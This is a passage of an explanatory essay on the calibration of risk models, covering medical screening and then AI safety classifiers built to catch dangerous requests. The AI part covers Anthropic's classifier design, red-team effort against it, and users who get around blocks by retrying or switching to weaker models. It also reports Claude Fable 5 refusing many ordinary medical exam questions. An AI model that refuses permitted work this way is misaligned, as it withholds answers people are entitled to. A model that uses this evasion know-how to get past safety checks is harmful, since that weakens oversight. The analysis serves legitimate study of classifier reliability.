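Someone in a well-off area with a true risk of 0.9% can therefore qualify for a scan, while someone in a poor area with a true risk of 1.3% may not. Robbins and colleagues point out that this could widen existing inequalities in screening.

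The models probably overestimate risk less among the people the programme invites, because research volunteers are healthier than average. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate in UK Biobank is half that of the general population. Missing data may also contribute, because all the models overestimated less among the 63% of participants with complete records. But LLPv2 also overestimates risk in English general practice records, which cover ordinary patients, so the volunteers' better health cannot be the whole explanation.

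A model that ranks people poorly selects fewer of those who will develop lung cancer, even when the threshold suits the model. If each model selected 41,107 people from the three cohorts, PLCOm2012 would include 859 of the 1,474 people who developed lung cancer within five years, and LLPv2 would include 791. The best models, which use more detail about smoking, would include 897.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of lung cancer risk prediction models* lists 14 comparisons of existing models, and PLCOm2012 performed best in seven. For the best performers it gives mostly AUCs, sensitivities and positive predictive values, which are little evidence of whether a stated risk of 1.51% is right. *Assessing eligibility for lung cancer screening using parsimonious ensemble machine learning models* reports calibration for two models, one for lung cancer deaths and one for diagnoses. Their expected-to-observed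 ratios in an American trial were 1.05 and 1.0, and their forecasts between 1% and 2% were particularly accurate.

### Heart disease

The new US guideline shows how much a threshold depends on the model used to estimate risk. Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026) reports that PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than those of the older equations. Someone at the previous guideline's 7.5% threshold would now have a predicted risk of about 4%, so keeping that threshold would have withdrawn the recommendation from many people whose health had not changed.

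The guideline lowered the thresholds instead, for two main reasons. In trials, the benefits of statins exceeded their potential harms at a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. Also, a 3% threshold with PREVENT covers about as many adults as a 5% threshold did with the old equations. Only the first reason supports 3% as a level of risk worth treating, and it applies only if about 3% of the people to whom PREVENT assigns a 3% risk have an event within ten years.

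The main evidence on calibration comes from *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (Khan, Matsushita and colleagues, 2024), which used data on 6.6 million adults. In the validation data sets, the median slope of observed against predicted cardiovascular risk was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men, where 1 is ideal. But in a quarter of the data sets the slope was 0.81 or lower. If the error is proportional, a slope of 0.81 means that people given a 3% risk have an observed risk of about 2.4%. The average follow-up was 4.8 years, although the forecasts cover ten.

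The 30-year forecasts are even harder to check, because treatment and living habits will probably have changed a great deal by the time anyone can compare them with outcomes. Yet these forecasts have a large effect on who is eligible for statins. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports that nearly 25 million more US adults are eligible than under the previous guideline. The largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised 30-year risk.

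### Suicide

Suicide is so rare that even a model that ranks people well by risk mostly flags people who will not die of it. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models. Most had an AUC of at least 0.8, but for most of the models that predicted deaths, at most 1% of the flagged patients died by suicide.

Suppose 20 of 100,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, and a model flags 5,000 patients, including 10 of those 20. The risk is 1 in 500 for flagged patients and 1 in 9,500 for the rest. Flagged patients are therefore 19 times as likely to die by suicide that year, but 99.8% of the flags are false positives and half of the deaths occur among unflagged patients.

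Critics conclude that such predictions should not guide care. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. The example supports the second instruction particularly well, because withholding treatment from unflagged patients would exclude half of those who die.

Kessler, Bossarte and colleagues (2020), in *Suicide prediction models*, agree that existing tools have little clinical value and may sometimes do harm. But they object to dismissing all such models because of a low positive predictive value, and argue for judging them by their net benefit for a specific decision. In their example, a supportive phone call might be worthwhile for patients with a risk of at least 1 in 1,000. At that threshold, calling the flagged patients has a net benefit of about 5 per 100,000, better than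 calling nobody or everybody. For hospital admission, with a threshold of 1 in 100, the net benefit is about −40 per 100,000.

This calculation assumes that the call helps. Kessler and colleagues note that there is not yet enough evidence about how well preventive measures work to set the threshold with any confidence. The dispute would remain even if the model were perfectly calibrated. For now, the case for using flags to offer extra support seems much stronger than the case for using them to refuse support.

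Checking calibration is also difficult. To have 15 expected deaths, a study would need 7,500 flagged patients, or about 140,000 patients without a flag.

### What undermines calibration in use

Many cancer risk models multiply a person's relative risk by the cancer rate in the population. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, describe how the widely used Tyrer–Cuzick model does this with rates from the Thames cancer registry for 2005 to 2009. If breast cancer has since become 10% more common at every age, all the model's risks are about 10% too low, even if its relative risks are exactly right. Updating the population rates corrects this error.

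However, population rates may not match those of the group in a study. BOADICEA's forecasts for UK Biobank women under 50 were too low, with a ratio of predicted to observed cases of 0.89. Petitjean and colleagues attribute this to the volunteers' breast cancer rate before 50, which was 58% higher than the population's. If they are right, raising the forecasts to fit UK Biobank would make them too high for other women of that age.

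Differences in ancestry can cause far larger errors. Among 14,243 non-White women in UK Biobank, BOADICEA predicted about 1,350 breast cancers but only 335 occurred, a ratio of 4.02. If the error were the same at every level, a forecast at NICE's 3% cut-off would correspond to a true risk of about 0.75%. The AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance, so scaling the forecasts down would not make the model useful for these women. The polygenic score is a likely cause of the overprediction, because its developers standardized it on women of European ancestry and variant frequencies differ between populations.

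The lung cancer models have similar problems abroad. *External Validation of Lung Cancer Prediction Models Combining Epidemiological Predictors* reports a ratio of 0.60 for PLCOm2012 among smokers in Guangzhou, China. The paper labels this ratio "E/O" but defines it as observed divided by expected, so the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 1.7, but it is unclear whether they were too high or too low.

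Screening changes the number of cancers diagnosed, because scans find some tumours years before they would cause symptoms and others that would never cause any. *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years* reports that the programme had found 7,193 cancers by March 2025, 63.1% of them at stage 1. Cancer Research UK puts the total above 10,000 by May 2026. Since the programme scans only people above the thresholds, the extra cancers appear only among those with high forecasts.

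Recalibrating to diagnoses from screened people could create a feedback loop. Suppose that 10,000 people each have a correct forecast of 2%, so 200 would normally be diagnosed within six years, but scans raise this to 260. An analyst who multiplies all forecasts by 1.3 to match will raise a forecast of 1.2% to 1.56%, which is above the screening threshold. More people will then have scans, which could raise diagnoses and forecasts again, although nobody's underlying risk has changed.

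Treatment has the opposite effect. If a model correctly estimates a group's untreated risk of a heart attack or stroke at 8%, and statins prevent a quarter of these events, only 6% of the group will have one. The model will appear to overestimate risk because doctors acted on its forecasts, and lowering the forecasts could deny statins to people who would benefit from them.

The way researchers count cases can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Brentnall and Cuzick warn against including every woman who developed cancer within five years but leaving out healthy women whose follow-up ended sooner. Suppose that 10,000 women each have a five-year risk of 1%, and that 2,000 of them leave the study halfway through. About 90 cancers will be observed, but only about 80 are expected among the women kept in the analysis. The ratio of expected to observed cancers is then 0.89, so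 a perfectly calibrated model seems to underestimate risk.

### What recalibration has achieved

The Liverpool researchers have revised LLPv2, and the new version, LLPv3, is much better calibrated. In UK Biobank, the expected-to-observed ratio fell from 2.16 to 1.20, while the AUC barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. But calibration still differed between groups. LLPv3's ratio was 1.69 in the least deprived quarter and 0.82 in the most deprived, so it now underestimates risk in the group where lung cancer is most common.

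A programme that adopted LLPv3 would also need a lower threshold. In the three cohorts that Robbins and colleagues studied, a threshold of 1.3% on LLPv3 selects as many people as a threshold of 2.3% on LLPv2. Keeping the threshold at 2.5% would exclude many people who now qualify for a scan.

Researchers sometimes refit the whole model instead. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts narrowed heart arteries in patients with chest pain. Researchers built it with data from 18 European and American centres, then tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its forecasts were too high there, even though the disease was more common (44% compared with 31%), which would normally make them too low. They were also too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Re-estimating the effect of every predictor improved the calibration. Innsbruck had over 2,000 cases to fit, far more than most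 hospitals would have for a disease that affects 1 person in 100.

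## How reliable are classifiers that look for rare dangerous requests to AI systems?

Medical researchers can check a risk model against cancer registries, but no registry records which requests to a chatbot were dangerous. AI companies know exactly how often their safety classifiers flag a request, but without such a record they know much less about how often the classifiers are right.

A safety classifier scores each exchange, meaning a user's request together with the model's reply. If the score is above a cut-off, the company can block the reply, have a weaker model answer instead, or send the exchange to a human reviewer. These actions have different downsides, so they need different cut-offs.

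### Anthropic's two-stage system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations while the model writes its reply. This adds almost no computation, because the model already computes the activations. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model trained for the purpose examines the request and the reply together. The final score is a weighted average of the two stages' log-odds, with 55% of the weight on the probe.

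The researchers ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month starting in December 2025, in a trial that did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. In a million exchanges, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 flags.

Escalation makes the second stage's task easier. If the probe escalates 95% of dangerous exchanges, they are about 17 times as common among escalated exchanges as in all traffic. But the second stage cannot catch dangerous exchanges that the probe fails to escalate.

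In 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 0.38% for the first version of its classifiers, so the new system seems to flag about 87% less traffic. The two-stage design probably explains little of that drop, because when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Most of the difference must come from changes in cut-offs, training or traffic.

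The classifiers' scores are not calibrated probabilities. For most of their systems, the researchers chose the cut-off that would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They call this calibration, but it sets only how often the classifier flags an exchange. The classifiers were trained on artificial exchanges generated from written rules about what is allowed. The researchers decided how many of these were harmful, so there is no reason to expect a score of 0.5 to mean a 50% chance of danger in real traffic.

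### What a flag rate can and cannot reveal

Nobody has published the share of exchanges that are dangerous, so any calculation has to assume one. Suppose that 1 exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and that the system catches 90% of these. A million exchanges then contain 10 dangerous ones, of which the system catches 9. It flags 500 exchanges in all, so 1.8% of its flags are right. Catching all 10 with the same number of flags would raise that to only 2%.

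This would still be a very good classifier. A flag would multiply the odds of danger by about 1,800, compared with 40 for the coronavirus test described earlier. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate if the flag rate and sensitivity stay the same.

| Hypothetical base rate | Dangerous exchanges per million | Caught | Missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
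| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1.8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18% |

The flag rate limits the share of dangerous exchanges a system can catch. If 1,000 exchanges in a million were dangerous, a system that flags 500 in a million could catch at most half of them.

When false alarms far outnumber correct flags, a classifier's flag rate is almost no guide to its sensitivity. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is dangerous, a classifier that catches 90% of them and raises 491 false alarms per million exchanges flags 500 per million. If it caught only 10%, with the same number of false alarms, it would flag 492. The number of flags in a million exchanges varies by about 22 by chance, so nobody would notice the difference. With far more traffic, the difference would exceed the chance variation, but a small change in what harmless users ask about could shift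 the flag rate by the same amount.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper counts all refused queries. The two rates are nearly the same if dangerous requests are rare, but the trial did not measure whether they are.

Reviewers could read all 500 flagged exchanges and count the dangerous ones. If they found 9, they would know the positive predictive value, but not whether the system had missed 1 or 91. To learn that, they would also have to label a sample of unflagged exchanges, drawn more heavily from those the probe escalated. Finding nothing dangerous in a random sample of 100,000 would rule out more than about 30 misses per million, so the sensitivity would be at least 9/39, or 23%. That is a weak bound for so much reading, but it would exclude possibilities as bad as 91 misses.

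According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its classifiers had mistakenly been off for eleven months on the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people, mostly contractors, had generated 133 million exchanges there. Anthropic had a language model search everything they had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate safety tests, and 62 from neither. Staff read the 62 and 30 of the safety tests. They found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations covered material with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

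If the search would have found any misuse that occurred, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of about 1 in 44 million exchanges. That bound is far too low, because one person's exchanges are not independent. Counting people instead gives an upper bound of about 1 misuser in 17,000 people. Contractors may also differ greatly from the public, and nobody knows what share of misuse the search would have found.

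### The calibration of guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested the calibration of nine openly available guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, on 12 public data sets. All were poorly calibrated. For judging users' requests, the models' average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. For judging replies, it ranged from 11.4% to 28.0%.

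The models were mostly overconfident, and several gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. Even a model that classified requests well could be poorly calibrated. On a set of requests designed to get past safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 92.8%, but an ECE of 34.9%.

Liu and colleagues tried three corrections that need no retraining:

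- Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same number, like Platt scaling without the added constant.
- Contextual calibration gives the model a blank message and then rescales its outputs as if the right answer for that message were 50% safe and 50% unsafe.
- Batch calibration does something similar with the model's average output over a batch of real messages.

Contextual calibration helped most models a little with requests, and temperature scaling did better with replies, but neither was enough. The average for requests improved at most from 22.9% to 20.0%, and some models became much worse.

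WildGuard gave the blank message a 99.5% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplied the odds of "unsafe" for every message by 199. A 1% probability of being unsafe would become 67%. On OpenAI's moderation data, this raised the ECE from 33.8% to 58.7%. On HarmBench it reduced the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1%, but every request in that set is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe with complete confidence would have an ECE of zero.

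This is the reverse of the forecaster who gets a low ECE by always saying zero, and it is a general problem with test sets that contain many harmful items. Suppose that half the items in a test set are harmful and that a classifier is perfectly calibrated on it. If the base rate in real traffic is 1 in 100,000, the shift formula for rebalanced data gives these corrected probabilities:

| Probability on the balanced test set | Probability in real traffic |
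|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.999 | about 1 in 100 |
| 0.99999 | 1 in 2 |

The correction also assumes that harmless test items resemble harmless traffic, which they often don't. XSTest, one of the sets Liu and colleagues used, includes harmless requests designed to sound dangerous. Real traffic is mostly requests for help with code or emails.

A small test set also can't measure the false positive rate precisely enough. If a classifier raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless exchanges, its true false positive rate could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. In the example where the classifier catches 9 dangerous exchanges, only 0.3% of its flags would then be correct. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.05% to within 20% takes about 190,000 harmless exchanges.

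Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid these problems by measuring the two kinds of error on different data. They used real traffic to measure the flag rate and about 7,000 exchanges from hired testers to measure the share of harmful answers that got through. This design is sensible for comparing classifiers, but they did not report whether exchanges with a given score are dangerous as often as the score implies, and without a base rate, readers cannot work this out from the results.

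Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, so their figures may not apply to current ones. They also left out commercial moderation services, because those services' scores are not necessarily meant as probabilities.

### Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, with much broader classifiers than before. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that most requests about biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8.

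Those two statements are compatible. If 4% of sessions touched on biology or chemistry and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate would still be 4%. The average is therefore a poor guide to how often the classifiers would interrupt a doctor or a biologist. It also can't be compared with the 0.05% for the two-stage system, because it is a percentage of sessions rather than exchanges and covers more subjects.

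In July, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 eight sets of medical and biological questions (*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, 2026). The model refused a substantial share of the questions in six sets and almost none in the other two, which were about radiology images.

| Test | Questions | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
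| MedXpertQA, specialist questions in text | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedQA, medical licensing questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA, questions about research abstracts | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| PathVQA, questions about tissue images | 171 | 41.5% |
| RareBench, diagnosis of rare diseases | 1,122 | 99.4% |

These are ordinary exam and diagnostic questions, so nearly all the refusals were false alarms. Two older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any text set. Difficulty did not explain the refusals. Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the MedQA questions it answered, and most of the questions it failed to answer correctly were ones that all three other models got right.

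Okonkwo and colleagues could not establish the cause. They suspected that either the biology classifier was firing far outside its stated purpose or some other safeguard was at work. They were puzzled that Opus 4.8 had not answered any of the 1,945 refused questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, offers a simple explanation. Through the programming interface most testers used, a flag led to an outright refusal unless the tester had switched on the fallback.

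Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. That makes the biology classifier the most likely cause of the refusals, though it doesn't explain why the refusal rate was 8.0% on one test and 99.4% on another. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the RareBench prompt, the model still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 questions it had refused before.

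Other testers had similar trouble. *The Batch* reports fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in one general index, refusals on about 35% of tasks in a test of long projects, and refusals on nearly 100% of one tester's biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the score was 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 56% when refusals counted as failures. These numbers differ for the same product because a false positive rate depends on which harmless requests people send.

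In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, generated new training data and retrained it. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that users had complained of harmless requests triggering the safeguards and of sessions stopping mid-task. The model still hands over requests in fields such as virology and toxicology, now to Claude Opus 5.

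Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful content, but it doesn't report how much the classifier misses. The 85% figure doesn't show this either. In an invented example, the old classifier flagged 10,000 biology requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one flags 1,500. If the new one still catches all 10, the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) rises from 0.1% to 0.67%. If it catches only 5, the share still rises, to 0.33%. False alarms can therefore fall and the positive predictive value can rise even when the classifier misses half of the dangerous requests it used to catch.

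### When nobody knows the right label

Even investigators with access to a user's whole history may be unable to tell whether an exchange is dangerous, although the examples so far have assumed that each one either is or isn't. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used the company's models for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

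In one case, which began with a grant application for work on a mosquito-borne virus, the classifier blocked research that could help to develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. In two other cases, which involved toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because that classifier was meant to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds with possible medical uses. Whether those exchanges count as misses depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect.

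Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts. It describes most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for misuse. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN report by McPhillips, described all 35 as involving "potentially concerning activity". Depending on how a true event is defined, the number could be 35, a handful or, if the label requires proof of intent, zero. The positive predictive value of a classifier that flagged all of them would therefore range from 100% to 0%.

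A company can make the problem manageable by predicting something narrower, such as whether a trained reviewer would say that an exchange breaks a written rule. An analyst can then check calibration against reviewers' labels. But a calibrated probability that an exchange breaks the rule is not a probability that it causes harm. When a company rewrites the rule, as Anthropic did in August, the old and new probabilities describe different events and cannot be compared.

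Reviewers also make mistakes. In the example with 500 flags and 9 dangerous exchanges, reviewers who wrongly confirm 2% of the false alarms would confirm about 10 harmless exchanges, which is more than the total number of dangerous ones.

### How strict should the threshold be?

A classifier can have a low positive predictive value without being too strict. With 491 false alarms for every 9 dangerous exchanges caught, blocking is worthwhile if a miss is at least 55 times as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe when a miss means helping someone with a biological weapon.

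Making the classifier stricter is harder to justify, because the extra flags are less likely to be correct than the average flag. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the system in the example misses one dangerous exchange per million. Raising the flag rate from 0.05% to 5% would catch at most that one exchange and add about 49,500 false alarms per million. That would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 49,500 times as bad as a false alarm.

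A stricter classifier setting might be worth the extra false alarms, depending on how likely a missed request is to lead to an attack. Suppose a false alarm costs $10 in lost time and a successful attack would cost $1 trillion. If answering a dangerous request has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack, a miss has an expected cost of $10 million, the same as a million false alarms. If the chance is 1 in 100 million, the expected cost is $10,000, the same as a thousand false alarms. The stricter setting is justified in the first case but not in the second. Both probabilities are invented, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

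Anthropic justified its strict launch setting by arguing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find anywhere else, and that misuse could be catastrophic. It also argued that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Compared with that, a biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 lost nothing, and everyone else gained a better model. This is a good argument for a temporary measure, but it weakens with time, because the strict setting must then be compared with a more precise classifier instead of a delayed launch.

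One argument against strict classifiers is that false alarms were concentrated among people with medical and biological questions, for whom an answer may be worth far more than $10. Delaying vaccine research could itself lead to deaths. Having a weaker model answer the blocked requests reduces the harm, but many users of the programming interface got no answer at all.

Blocking a dangerous request may also prevent less harm than the attack would cause, because the attacker may get help from another model. In the first September case, a company that resold access to AI models had set up its service so that requests Claude refused went to a competitor's model. Blocking such a request prevents only the harm that the competitor's model would not have enabled.

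A stricter classifier helps least with the most skilled users, whose requests look like ordinary science. Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when intent is unclear, and that only verified users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities. Verification helps by lowering the base rate of dangerous requests. If they are 100 times rarer among verified users, the odds that a request with a given score is dangerous are also 100 times lower, so the company can allow far more requests. How much rarer they would be is uncertain, because the people in the September cases were working scientists, and at least one had a credible institution behind the research.

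### Users who adapt

When a classifier blocks requests that score high, people who persist in seeking a dangerous answer will move towards requests that score low. This undermines calibration most among low scores. A low-scoring request may then be much more likely to be dangerous than it was when the developers tested the classifier, while a high-scoring request is about as likely to be dangerous as before.

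It also makes the flag rate harder to interpret. A fall in flags could mean fewer dangerous requests, fewer false alarms, or that dangerous users have found a way around the classifier. In one of the September cases, a researcher worked for weeks on two of Anthropic's weaker models because the classifiers on its stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic regards this as a partial success, since the weaker models gave only limited help. But this researcher would look the same in a stronger model's flag rate as someone who had given up.

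A classifier gives less protection against users who keep trying. If it catches 90% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one past it. That user would almost certainly be flagged several times, so counting flags by account can reveal much more than judging each exchange alone, although a biology student may also set off several false alarms in an evening. Banning an account that collects many flags does not always help for long. After Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts, the operator returned within days.

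When users adapt, the effort needed to defeat a classifier is a more useful measure than the share of past requests it catches. Hired testers spent about 1,700 hours on some 198,000 attempts to defeat the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues report that the testers found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to discover. Most users would not spend that long, but a state-supported laboratory easily could.
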